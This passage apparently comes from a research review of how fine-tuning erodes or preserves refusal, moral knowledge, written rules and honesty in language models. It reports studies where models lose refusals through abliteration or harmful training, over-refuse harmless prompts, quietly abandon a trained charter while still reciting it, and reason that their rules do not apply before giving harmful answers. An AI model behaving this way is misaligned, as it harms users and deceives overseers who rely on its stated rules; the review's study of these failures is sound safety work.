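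The model learned each of the nine pairs of tasks in both orders. In every pair, it forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task than when it was the capability task. The average loss was about 18 percentage points for safety and 4 for capability. The worst case was a set of questions about social bias, where accuracy fell by 46.85 points after the model learned to answer common-sense questions. In the reverse order, accuracy on the common-sense questions fell by 16.87 points.

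Ung and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the error around the weights that the first task had produced. If the model has settled at a minimum, where small changes in any direction raise the error, then later training raises it by roughly

½ Δᵀ H Δ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the change in the weights, H describes how the error curves around the minimum, and ρ is the steepest curvature. A sharp minimum (large ρ) is like a narrow valley, in which a short step sideways already leads uphill. Two of the three safety tasks ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks. Across all six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though six tasks are few for such an estimate. The formula also suggests taking smaller steps in later training, and a lower learning rate for the second task did reduce the forgetting.

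The three safety tasks were labelling statements as toxic or not, answering questions about bias, and responding gracefully to criticism of something unsafe the model had said. None of them tested refusal, and the researchers deliberately avoided the chat version of Llama-2 because its refusals could have interfered. The result is therefore consistent with what happens to refusal but doesn't measure it. The customer can do little about the order of training, because the developer has already finished the safety training, but going back over 5% of the safety data nearly restored the lost performance.

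The loss was also uneven across groups, which an average safety score would not show. After training on any of the three capability tasks, the model's ability to label toxic statements fell most for statements about Muslims.

Further training does not always weaken refusal. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) started with models that had lost most of their refusals and fine-tuned them on OpenOrca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Only about 0.1% of its answers are refusals, by the researchers' estimate, yet 1,024 training steps restored much of the lost behaviour. Training with a reward model, which gave harmful answers low scores but supplied no refusals to copy, did not have this effect. "Harmless" is therefore too coarse a description of a fine-tuning dataset to predict its effect on refusal. One harmless dataset may contain a few refusals for the model to imitate while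 another contains none, and this difference could determine whether training strengthens or weakens refusal.

### Refusal, flattery and optimism

A developer might hope that protecting refusal will also protect other good habits, or that improving something else will strengthen refusal. Resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an obvious candidate because a model that praises a bad business plan, like one that helps with a harmful request, gives users what they asked for.

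In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested the connection between sycophancy and refusal in three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion weights. They trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. During training in some runs, they added a pattern of activations associated with sycophancy, so the weights had less sycophancy to learn, and they removed the pattern before testing. They measured sycophancy on 400 prompts and refusal on 296 clearly harmful requests.

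Adding the sycophancy pattern changed refusal much less than it changed sycophancy. In the largest model, it cut sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training and raised refusal by 1.7. In the smallest, it cut sycophancy by 43 points and refusal by 7.1. Reversing the pattern made all three models more sycophantic without consistently weakening their refusals. Random patterns sometimes raised refusal as much as the sycophancy pattern did, so the small gain may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

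The connection was stronger when users applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a short appeal to each harmful request, based on praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers lowered refusal of these requests by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the small, medium and large models. Selected versions trained with the added pattern recovered 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points, but the researchers used a single training seed and describe the recipes behind these recoveries as exploratory. The losses are more useful to someone updating a model, because they suggest that training on agreeable answers can weaken refusal under pressure. Tests without pressure may miss part of this loss. However, the study's sycophancy prompts included harmful requests, so the training answers may have directly taught some compliance.

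A response can also refuse and flatter at once. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models and found that 1,658 responses (18.78%) were "hedged refusals", which passed the test's main verdict but scored 3.0 or higher for sycophancy. A count of refusals would have recorded them all as successes.

Weakening refusal can affect behaviour with no obvious connection to it. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with "abliterated" versions of each, which had been altered so that they rarely refuse. The four models predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused this task, so the alteration had no refusals to remove.

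Given the same evidence, the altered versions still predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to argue against their own decision. Their stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma (by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1) and rose in Qwen (by 0.109). If the alteration had only made the models less inhibited, one would expect confidence to rise in both.

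This is a draft by one independent researcher, who tested one task, in Polish, on altered models from a single supplier. Of the three hypotheses Fafuła registered in advance, the shift towards optimism was confirmed and the one about low confidence was not. The analysis of doubt words became exploratory because the word list came after the data. The models also weren't altered by ordinary fine-tuning, so an update that happens to weaken refusal might have different side effects or none.

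The two studies are compatible, since one changes sycophancy and measures refusal while the other changes refusal and measures something else. Together they give a developer little reason to treat a refusal score as a measure of the model's other dispositions, but they do give a reason to retest confidence and judgement whenever refusal has changed a lot.

### Why refusal gets measured most

Refusal is prominent in safety research partly because it is easy to score. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", as many earlier studies had. A short program can check thousands of responses this way at almost no cost, without an expert or even the right answers to the questions.

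Honesty takes more work to test than refusal. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects a model's behaviour, detects refusals mainly by key phrases. To detect made-up answers, it needs questions with known answers, such as which US state has Borah Peak as its highest mountain. This works for trivia, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents would have to write such questions and check the answers itself.

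Phrase matching detects memorised refusals but, as Arditi and colleagues point out, doesn't check whether a response makes sense or contains harmful content, so they used a second model to judge the content. It also works badly for NEST, because only 0.21% of NEST's training answers for Llama open with a conventional refusal phrase. A test based on such openings could count a model as complying when it declines by explaining the problem. Phrase matching, the test that needs the fewest resources, is therefore most accurate for stock refusals, which are also the kind that continued training damaged most.

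The attack success rate can mislead even when a test classifies every response correctly, because a model that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible score. Training on refusals alone can produce a model close to this. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned several models on about 700 refusals for each category of harm, as a baseline for its own more selective method. Most of the resulting models refused nearly every harmless prompt as well as the harmful ones. They would pass a safety test made only of harmful requests despite being unusable.

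The mildest case was a Gemma model trained to refuse hateful requests. It refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts and 18.6% of the harmless ones, while the selective method's version refused 91.0% and 1.2%. By attack success rate the first model is far better, with 0.4% against 9.0%. A simple way to include both kinds of error is to subtract:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

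The first model scores 81.0, the second scores 89.8, and a model that refuses everything scores zero. The subtraction gives the two errors equal weight, which suits a customer-service assistant better than a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Indiscriminate refusal can spoil research as well as products. As a control, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained models on refusals to test whether the content of the training answers explained a loss of safety. The results couldn't distinguish a model that had stayed safe from one that could no longer respond selectively, because both would pass every safety measure in the study. The study left the control unresolved.

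The harmless prompts in such a test also need to be hard. Few models refuse to give a soup recipe, but some refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Zhang and colleagues checked NEST on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Before the continued training, Llama with NEST refused 9.6% of the harmless requests and 75.5% of the unsafe ones, compared with 9.2% and 76.0% with fixed refusals. NEST's lower harmful rate on AdvBench therefore didn't come from refusing everything, but NEST made the model no better at telling the two kinds of request apart on XSTest.

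## Knowledge of norms: what survives when refusal does not

A model may keep its knowledge of norms after it stops refusing harmful requests. This knowledge covers three abilities: recognising that a request is harmful, judging whether someone's conduct is right or wrong, and knowing a developer's written rules.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It could recognise most harmful requests from words such as "malware" and still be unable to judge whether a friend was wrong to break a promise. Moral insight alone would not tell it whether a particular developer lets its model give legal advice, because the developer has to decide that and write it down. Experiments also measure the three abilities in different ways, so showing that one has survived does little to show whether the others have.

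### Recognising harm after harmful training

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate patterns of activations, so fine-tuning could damage refusal without damaging the recognition of harm. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, using three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models then complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. Next, they trained probes on the models' activations for 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about cybersecurity, taken at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

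They scored the probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false alarms as the probe's threshold changes. An equivalent definition is easier to picture:

AUC = P(score of a random harmful request > score of a random harmless request)

A probe that performs at chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In the later layers of all three fine-tuned models, the AUC stayed above 0.97, almost the same as before the harmful training. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe would rank them correctly about 97 times in 100, even though the model would help with nearly all harmful requests.

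Tian and colleagues trained a separate probe for each version of each model. A new probe can find information that has moved to a different place in the activations, so the result doesn't show that the model still uses the information as it did before. A probe can also score well by picking up words that harmful requests tend to share, which takes no understanding of harm.

Another approach is to measure how little help a damaged model needs to refuse again. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, retraining on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without retraining, forcing each response to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.70% to 34.85% in one version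 of LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 59.60% to 2.12% in another.

The paper argues that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because a fixed apology contains none. This is plausible, but the apology may also have caused over-refusal, since a refusal naturally follows "I'm sorry" whatever the user asked.

### Moral judgement in OLMo-3

Judging conduct takes more than spotting dangerous requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens to a model's ability to judge conduct. It mainly concerns OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, has released copies saved during pretraining and later stages of training.

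Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's average activations for morally loaded and neutral text to find where it represents moral content. In one illustrative pair, the moral text describes a woman returning extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, while the neutral text describes her counting her change before leaving. Three datasets of such text gave three directions, which together define what the paper calls the moral subspace.

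This subspace formed early. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, its cosine similarity to the fully trained version was 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. The later stages, including reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), left it there. At all 25 points examined, a probe could tell moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy, which is reassuring, although perfect scores can't reveal a small decline.

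A pretrained model does not habitually refuse requests, but its activations for harmful and harmless requests already differ along some direction. In OLMo-3, the cosine similarity between that direction and the finished model's refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This is higher than chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070, but it means that safety training created most of the refusal direction.

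The paper compares 0.155 with 0.999, which exaggerates the contrast because 0.999 describes pretraining alone. A fairer comparison is with 0.757, which also covers the change from the pretrained model to the finished one, and the gap is still large.

Reblitz-Richardson then removed the refusal direction. OLMo-3's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but it judged conduct about as well as before, scoring 0.73 on moral judgement compared with 0.75. It had refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with, though, so removing the direction might weaken moral judgement more in a model with stronger safety training.

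A further experiment asked what moral content refusal depends on. It used 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's money and one for help with managing it honestly. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other and measured how far refusal and moral judgement shifted. Copying along only k moral directions gives a share of the full effect:

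R(k) = shift from copying k moral directions / shift from copying everything

| Moral directions copied (k) | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single harm direction, with no other moral content, had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. About three-quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo-3 lies outside the moral directions. Refusal there seems to respond to a fairly simple signal of harm and to make little use of the model's other moral knowledge.

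A single author did this work, and the copying experiment gave a conclusive answer for only one model. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, although the levelling-off appeared again in a second batch of 19 pairs.

Llama-3.1-8B also behaved differently. Its refusals drew on moral content about as broadly as its judgements did (0.85 and 0.79 on the same kind of measure), and removing refusal lowered its moral-judgement score from 0.75 to 0.604. Removing random directions left the score at about 0.747, so general damage doesn't explain the fall. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two, but there were too few pairs to draw a firm conclusion. A developer who finds that an update has weakened refusal can't assume from the OLMo-3 result that moral judgement is unharmed, especially in a Llama model.

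### Values taught late in training

OLMo-3 learned its moral distinctions from an enormous amount of ordinary text. When ordinary text doesn't teach a value strongly enough, developers can add it in mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads documents written to teach that value. Values added this way are learned from much less text.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals as their test case, partly because ordinary safety training hardly addresses it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand invented reports in which institutions found that considering animal welfare led to better results. On ANIMA, a set of questions about animals in farming, research and city planning, the model scored 76.8%. A model trained on question-and-answer pairs about animals scored 40.4%, though it was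 also trained on far less text.

The researchers then gave both models ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to tell apart. The document-trained model had lost most of its extra compassion, while the other model's score had risen, perhaps because it had become better at answering questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that values taught through documents may need deliberate protection in later training.

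The subject of the later training matters too. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a similar model that scored 60.2% on the English questions in a newer version of ANIMA. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as brainstorming and summarising, and another on 5,000 programming exercises. The copy trained on helpfulness fell to 35.7%, while the copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, not significantly different from the original model's score.

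One question came from a rancher who had several hundred wild horses on the property and was thinking of culling them. The helpful copy recommended culling and gave a budget for shooting the horses from the air. The programming copy also called culling the quickest solution, but it said that killing the horses humanely would be difficult, and it described fertility control and adoption. Both answers are useful to the rancher, so a test of helpfulness would probably not show what the helpful copy had lost.

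Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve giving advice and opinions, while programming uses different parts of what the model has learned. They didn't examine the models' internals to test this. The helpful copy also did worse on control questions, which test whether a model shows concern only for things that could plausibly feel. It scored 22%, compared with 56% before the training and 78% for the programming copy. The helpfulness data may have made the model worse at answering in general, reducing its compassion along with other abilities.

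Training on programming didn't protect compassion under reinforcement learning either. The compassion score fell to 30.3% after training on programming and to 15.4% after training on helpfulness. The two runs used different reward models, so the subject may not be the only cause of the difference. Results on a broader test of moral reasoning varied widely between runs. The programming copy scored 25.5 percentage points higher than the helpfulness copy on 67 English questions in one run, but only 2.8 points higher on the 67 English questions in a multilingual run.

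Neither study tested whether brief retraining would restore the lost compassion, so it could still be in the weights. Both scored the models' written responses, whereas the OLMo-3 study found its stable subspace by examining activations. A model might still represent an animal's suffering internally but answer a rancher without mentioning it.

### Knowing a norm and giving it up

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) separates missing knowledge from unused knowledge more directly. The researchers built 9,261 situations from descriptions of social customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the source, the host should put it aside to open later. The researchers asked three models for advice and sometimes added a false statement of the custom to the prompt, such as a claim that hosts open presents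 at once.

Llama-3.1-8B gave advice that fitted the real custom in 58.2% of cases when the prompt named only the country, and in 17.6% when it also contained the false statement. The false statement had overridden the model's knowledge without removing it. Arif and colleagues showed this by preventing the model from drawing on the false statement at any layer while it wrote its answer. For customs the model had described correctly from the country alone, the share of correct advice rose from 25.5% to 88.9%. For the others, it rose only from 7.3% to 13.9%.

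How often a model gave correct advice despite a false claim in the prompt depended mostly on where the claim seemed to come from. Llama gave correct advice only 6.5% of the time when the prompt attributed the claim to a guide to local customs, and 43.2% of the time when the user expressed doubt about it. A hospital's assistant that reads uploaded documents would encounter the more persuasive kind of claim, because a document looks like an authority.

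The researchers then fine-tuned the models to give better advice when told only the country. A second version of the training added other prompts, including some with false statements that the model had to correct before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct advice for countries that appeared in training.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Country only | With a true statement | With a false statement |
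|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| | Country only | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| | With false statements to correct | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 63.9 | 93.5 | 16.8 |
| | Country only | 73.9 | 99.8 | 4.0 |
| | With false statements to correct | 71.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | None | 73.7 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| | Country only | 78.2 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| | With false statements to correct | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

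Training on the country alone taught all three models more about customs but also made them easier to mislead. A developer who tested only their knowledge would have called the update an improvement. Adding false statements for the models to correct solved most of the problem, and it worked about as well for eight countries left out of the training. The models had apparently learned how to treat doubtful claims, which is more useful than knowing more customs. But they also became somewhat too wary of true statements, following them less often than before any fine-tuning.

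Opening a present too early isn't a safety failure. A description of a whole country's customs will also be wrong about many of its people, and Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false claims could dismiss someone describing a real custom of their own community. It's also unclear whether a false claim about a moral rule, such as one about privacy, would mislead a model as easily as a false claim about presents.

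### Written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both write down how their models should behave and have tried to train these rules into the models' weights. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to identify which safety policies apply to a request and reason about them before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the alternative, putting all the policies in every prompt, makes the prompts very long. Anthropic has trained models on documents about the constitution that sets out their intended character.

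There seems to be no public test of whether either company's released models can still state and interpret these rules after a later round of training. The closest evidence is about how models behave, and it is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the effects of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training for capabilities. But it also reports that some effects of mid-training on alignment documents disappeared after training for capabilities, and that a small amount of conflicting data could erase them.

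That last result comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which tested what happens to invented rules. The model plays a clerk who assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. Under a written charter, the clerk first rules out unqualified crews, then prefers the crew with the fewest voyages that year, regardless of price. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million word fragments of text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether to follow the charter or choose by price.

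When the two reasons later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the clerk broke the charter to save money. This version followed the charter 13% of the time. The two versions were much alike in conversation. Both could recite the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, so quizzing the model on its rules would not have revealed the change.

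Models can also come to follow written rules less often without seeing any conflicting examples. In a second invented setting, models were trained on text describing eight rules of a fictional programming language, Python 4, and then on examples that used only four of them. The table shows how often each model followed the other four rules in tests designed to call for them.

| Model | Before the examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
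|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion weights | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma, 31 billion weights | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM, 110 billion weights | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

This matters for ordinary updates because a customer's dataset will usually illustrate only a few of a developer's rules. The hospital's dataset on treatment guidelines might include many examples of admitting uncertainty but none of keeping an employee's diagnosis from an employer. The model could then become less likely to apply the confidentiality rule, even though no example contradicts it.

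These rules were fictional, with little support from anything else the models had learned, and most conditions had only one training run. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones tested here. Learning the rules first did help in a more realistic setting. The team repeated a published experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B reads documents explaining safety rules before learning from examples. When 2% of those examples broke the rules, the model scored 0.31 on a test of harmful actions by agents, compared with 0.65 for a model that hadn't read the documents. The model that had read them scored 0.06 when none of the examples broke the rules, so the documents reduced the harm from rule-breaking examples but didn't prevent it.

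### Does knowledge that survives need protection?

A developer who can store only a limited number of examples could reasonably choose none that teach norms. The moral subspace in OLMo-3 survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without special measures to preserve it, and information about harm remained readable even after training designed to make models harmful. Reteaching a model that theft is wrong would take up training time that honesty or refusal might need more.

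This argument is fairly strong for moral distinctions that a model learned in pretraining. It is weaker for compassion added by training on a few thousand documents and for a developer's own rules, which no large body of ordinary text will keep reinforcing. It also assumes that a model will use any knowledge that researchers can find in it.

Even simple facts don't always meet that assumption. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a Qwen model twenty facts one after another. Even after the model had stopped answering questions about an early fact, it could still assign the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it did before learning it. Early facts stayed usable for longer when the later ones came as varied examples instead of one repeated sentence. By the same reasoning, a model might still assign a high probability to the wording of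 a confidentiality rule when it can no longer work out what the rule requires.

Khursheed and colleagues produced a harder case, in which a model used its knowledge of the rules to excuse breaking them. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules. These covered honesty and avoiding harm, but also a preference for certain cheeses. The original model lacked this preference, so the effect of the training was easy to see. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

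Without the constitution, the share of such requests that got seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% by then and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. A version trained without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so even the delay doesn't seem to have come from knowing that rule.

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on the constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is only a small weapon. After the same reinforcement learning, the original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Neither putting the constitution back in the instructions at the start of the conversation nor beginning the model's reasoning with a reminder brought the rate of harmful answers down to anywhere near its earlier level. Missing knowledge can't explain that,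 because the rules were in the prompt.

The experiment deliberately trained the model to break the rules, and most updates are much milder. Retraining on a few example refusals might still have worked, since it is a stronger remedy than a reminder. But the experiment shows that intact knowledge of norms is not a safeguard by itself, at least when later training rewards a model for getting around them.

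Surviving knowledge is still valuable because it probably makes lost refusals quick to restore, but the connection between that knowledge and the model's behavior needs protecting. The correction examples used by Arif and colleagues strengthened that connection by making the model apply a norm despite a contrary claim in the prompt. The hospital's assistant probably doesn't need more training on why medical privacy matters, but it may need similar practice at withholding a diagnosis when an uploaded memo includes a claim that employers are entitled to see it.

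## Honesty and calibration: knowing the limit and saying so

An honest model needs information about its knowledge boundary, which separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. It also needs the habit of expressing that information. A model that invents the attendance at a village football match may lack either the information or the habit.

Models seem to learn to say when they don't know something mostly after pretraining. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 models on questions that nobody could answer, such as questions about an invented animal, and on similar questions with real answers. A pretrained Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights declined 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a question had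 an answer. The chat version declined 25.5% and 10.1%, respectively. GPT-4, the best of the 12, still answered about 35% of the unanswerable questions.

Fine-tuning can easily damage a habit that a model learned late and incompletely. The damage is harder to repair if the model also loses the information about where its knowledge ends.

### Information that survives fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from HotpotQA. The model then began inventing answers to questions it should have declined. The researchers measured this with FalseQA, a set of questions built on false premises. Such a question might ask which engineer moved the Eiffel Tower to Lyon.

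The researchers tried two ways of finding out what the model had lost. One was to retrain it with refusal-aware instruction tuning (RAIT), which uses "I don't know" as the training answer for questions the model gets wrong. Honesty recovered substantially after only 60 training steps. This resembles the quick recovery of old facts that Zheng and colleagues found, and it suggests that the model could still detect its limits but had stopped expressing them.

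Shi and colleagues' other method was to train probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's activations. The probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model without retraining. This is stronger evidence than Tian and colleagues had for the recognition of harm, because they trained a new probe for each version of a model. An old probe works only if the information has stayed in much the same place and form.

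A question with a false premise is unanswerable for everyone, so the probes could succeed by detecting odd questions rather than gaps in what this particular model has learned. An update should also change what the model marks as unknown. Once the hospital's assistant has learned a new dose, for example, it should stop marking that dose as unknown. The experiment shows that the model can still distinguish sound questions from unsound ones, but it is weaker evidence that the model can identify which drugs it has learned about.

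### Restoring selected neurons

If fine-tuning damages only a model's ability to express its limits, a developer might be able to repair it by changing a small part of the network. Shi and colleagues designed a five-step method for this called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR). A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that produce one output number.

1. Measure how much each neuron matters to honesty and to the new task. The researchers use 128 examples of each and average the squared gradient of the error, which gives two importance scores, s_honesty and s_task.
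2. Rank the neurons in each layer by s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task), and keep the top half. A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task gets 4 × log 4, or about 5.5. One that scores 4 and 8 gets about −2.8, because restoring it would probably damage the task.
3. Find the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning moved the selected neurons furthest, relative to their original size.
4. In those layers, set the selected neurons back to their values before fine-tuning. Half of the neurons in 40% of the layers comes to about 20% of the weights.
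5. Adjust the restored neurons so that they work with the others, which keep their fine-tuned values.

The last step is necessary because the restored neurons used to work alongside neighbours that have since changed. For each weight k that stays changed, the method calculates a correction:

c_k = (tuned weight − original weight) / [H⁻¹]_kk × (column k of H⁻¹)

H describes how quickly a layer's output on the honesty examples moves away from the original output as the weights change together. The formula uses H to spread the correction across the restored weights. The correction grows with the size of the change left in place.

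HCNR is fast because it involves no further training. It repaired the model in about 4 minutes using 256 examples, while RAIT took about 9 minutes and 5,000 examples. HCNR also largely preserved what the model had learned from HotpotQA, where accuracy fell from 30.65% to 30.30%, compared with 27.05% after RAIT.

### When refusing everything looks like honesty

It is harder to say how honest the repaired model is, because the study's two main scores can disagree. One is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's refusals that were for unanswerable questions) with recall (the share of the unanswerable questions that it refused):

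F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other measure is the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. Replay, which here means mixing some "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training, raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.51 to 67.05, but the gap fell from 23.34 points to 2.28.

The explanation is that half of the test's questions are unanswerable. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) introduced the test, FalseQA, which consists of 2,365 pairs, each matching a false-premise question with an answerable one. A model that declines every question has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7. Replay scored only 0.4 points more.

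With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, one can calculate the refusal rate on each kind from the published scores. If u is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions and a is the rate on answerable ones, F1 equals 2u / (1 + u + a), and the gap is u − a. The last two columns of the table come from solving these equations, assuming both scores count refusals the same way.

| Method, on FalseQA | F1 | Gap (points) | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
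|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.51 | 23.34 | 50% | 26% |
| Replay | 67.05 | 2.28 | 99% | 97% |
| RAIT | 68.59 | 20.93 | 86% | 65% |
| HCNR | 68.30 | 17.60 | 89% | 71% |
| Declining everything | 66.67 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The model trained with replay declined nearly every question. Shi and colleagues noticed its poor gap and left it out of a later comparison, but a developer who looked only at F1 on this test could have chosen it. The result comes from one way of mixing in the examples, so replay with a better balance of answered and declined questions might do much better.

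HCNR also did badly here, leaving the model with a smaller gap than no repair, and the model declined about 71% of the questions it should have answered. It did better on the other four tests. On questions about invented things such as animals and medicines, the gap rose from 13.78 to 35.80 points, the largest of any method. But the same calculation suggests that the repaired model declined about 46% of the matching questions about real things, up from about 10%. HCNR made the model better at separating the two kinds of question on most tests, but also much more likely to decline.

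The RAIT row also weakens the evidence from retraining. RAIT produced the quick recovery after 60 steps, but in this comparison it raised F1 while slightly narrowing the gap. Some of the recovery may therefore have been a general tendency to say "I don't know". The probes avoid this problem because they measure whether the activations separate the two kinds of question, not how often the model declines.

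According to the abstract, HCNR recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but the main table omits the original model's scores, so readers can't use it to check that figure. In their own tests, developers would find it simplest to report both refusal rates, as with refusals of harmful requests.

### What it means to be 90% sure

For most questions, a model can answer and indicate how sure it is, rather than choose between a confident answer and "I don't know". It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If only 60% of those answers are correct, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

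Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to all of a model's answers. It sorts them into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many answers each bin contains:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the same model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right. The gap in that bin is zero, so the ECE over all 200 answers is 15 points. The confident answers still have a 30-point gap, and people are least likely to check those.

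A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but a pharmacist couldn't tell from this which answers to check. The Brier score detects this problem better. It averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the ideal score is 0. The model that always reports 60% scores 0.24, and the overconfident group of answers above scores 0.33.

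In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish three kinds of confidence, which can differ: the probabilities a model gives to its words, the confidence it states ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining. A nurse sees only the text, so well-calibrated probabilities wouldn't help her if the assistant wrote every answer in the same assured tone. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem, with models rarely hedging in ordinary language unless told to.

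### Coverage can fall before accuracy does

A developer can use a model's probabilities to produce a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The actual rate is called coverage.

For multiple-choice questions, the developer starts with perhaps 200 questions that have known answers and weren't in the model's training data. Each gets a score of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model gave the right answer a low probability. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 181st smallest as the threshold, because 90% of 201 rounds up to 181. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time holds if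 the new questions resemble the stored ones and the model hasn't changed since the developer set the threshold.

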